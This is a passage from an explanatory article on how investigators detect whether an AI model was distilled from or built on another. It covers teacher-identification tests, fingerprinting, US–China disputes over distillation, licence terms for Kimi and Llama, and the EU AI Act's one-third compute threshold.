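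| Detection, with no students of that teacher used to set the cut-off | 19 students | 61% |
| Detection, with other students of R1 used to set the cut-off | 7 public models | 93% |

The method can identify a teacher from very little training data. In one experiment, it picked the right teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. It is much less reliable at detecting whether the teacher is among the candidates at all, which an accusation depends on. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and had no other students of that teacher to set the cut-off with, the method wrongly named one of the remaining candidates in 5 of 19 cases. It also recognised only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, probably because that model doesn't write out long reasoning and so leaves a fainter trace.

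The failure without reasoning matters because several companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. An investigator who suspects distillation from such a model may have nothing suitable to compare. The tests also cover only students that learned from one teacher at the end of training, so they don't show whether the trace would survive training on trillions of tokens of other text.

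Another problem is that a network trained from random weights has no earlier base model to use as the reference. Rawat and colleagues found that an older or smaller model from the same family can work instead, but a developer with something to hide might not publish one. When they applied the method to models with unknown teachers, Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked most like a student of DeepSeek-R1. They consider this result preliminary because leading models may already have learned from one another in complicated ways.

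If the student's weights are public, investigators have another option. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test for distillation that needs those weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. The test generates its own inputs and scores how the models respond to them. The paper's experiments include image generators.

The owner of a teacher model can also prepare in advance. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) adjust the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on its answers shows a detectable bias. They use a stand-in model to predict which words will leave the strongest trace. In tests on mathematics, conversation and program code, the method detected students more clearly than earlier marks did for the same loss of quality, even when the student's architecture was unknown. It can't help with answers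 the teacher has already given.

### The US and Chinese positions on distillation

AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to one US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitment.

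In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. In July, it had claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

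Both governments have an interest in how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Tests like those of Rawat and colleagues can't settle this, because they estimate whether a model learned from another, not how much that improved it.

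American companies also build directly on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to several products, including Composer 2, that prominent US developers have based on Chinese open models. Using published weights this way is generally lawful if the developer follows the licence, so the legal question is usually about credit and commercial terms.

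### What the licences require

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 is a standard permissive software licence with one added condition. If a product using the model or a derivative has more than 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display "Kimi K2". In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the same clause for Kimi K2.5 and asked why Cursor had not displayed the name. Cursor's unpublished agreement with Moonshot may have replaced this condition.

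The current licence, for Kimi K3, is stricter. It keeps the display rule at the same thresholds, with the new name. It also requires any company that sells access to AI models as a service, and whose group has earned more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before making any commercial use of Kimi K3 or models derived from it. Avoiding that negotiation would give a large hosting company a stronger motive to conceal a Kimi K3 base than avoiding the label would.

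Below these thresholds, a developer can use Kimi K2 or K2.5 commercially without displaying the name. The developer would have no licensing reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars hiding the model's origin, but might still want to hide it to impress customers or investors.

Meta's licences also cover distillation. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another AI model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta has the same rule for Llama 3.2. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers could not use the outputs of Llama 2 or Llama 3 to train other models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards they can if they give credit.

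A developer who distills a recent Llama model into a new network therefore avoids inheriting its weights but must still name the source. The Kimi K2 condition refers only to the software and its derivative works, so it is less clear whether a student trained on Kimi's answers would be covered. Meta could use a weight test to show that someone had reused Llama's weights, but for distillation it would have to rely on the less certain methods for identifying a teacher.

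### The EU's one-third threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. As a guide, the Commission looks for further training that used more than a third of the original model's training compute, an extra-training ratio above 0.33.

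For Qwen2.5 7B, the European Commission's threshold would be 6 trillion tokens, or about $526,000 of GPU time. An outside company that repeated the 5.5-trillion-token run behind Qwen2.5-Coder would fall just below it. The Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, so Alibaba doesn't count as a modifier. Cursor's ratio of about 3 for Composer 2 would be nine times the threshold, if its published shares are based on compute as the Commission counts it.

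A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those that the law classes as posing systemic risk. A 7.6-billion-parameter model would reach the lower threshold after training on only about 730 billion tokens, which takes $64,000 of GPU time.

The new provider has duties only for its modification. It has to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A company that hid its base model and claimed to have trained from scratch would be in a worse position, because it would be presenting itself as the provider of the whole model and would have to publish a summary of pretraining data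 it had never used.

The AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, that total includes the compute used to train any existing weights the developer started from, but not the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. By the earlier rough estimates, Composer 2's total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of it inherited from Kimi K2.5. Hiding a base model could therefore also mean underreporting a figure that determines which duties apply.

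The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Crossing the threshold doesn't release a company from the base model's licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines "apply solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws", and a licence is a separate matter between the two developers. A model also doesn't stop being a derivative at the threshold. Llemma has had about the threshold amount of further training, and its weights still clearly match Llama 2's.
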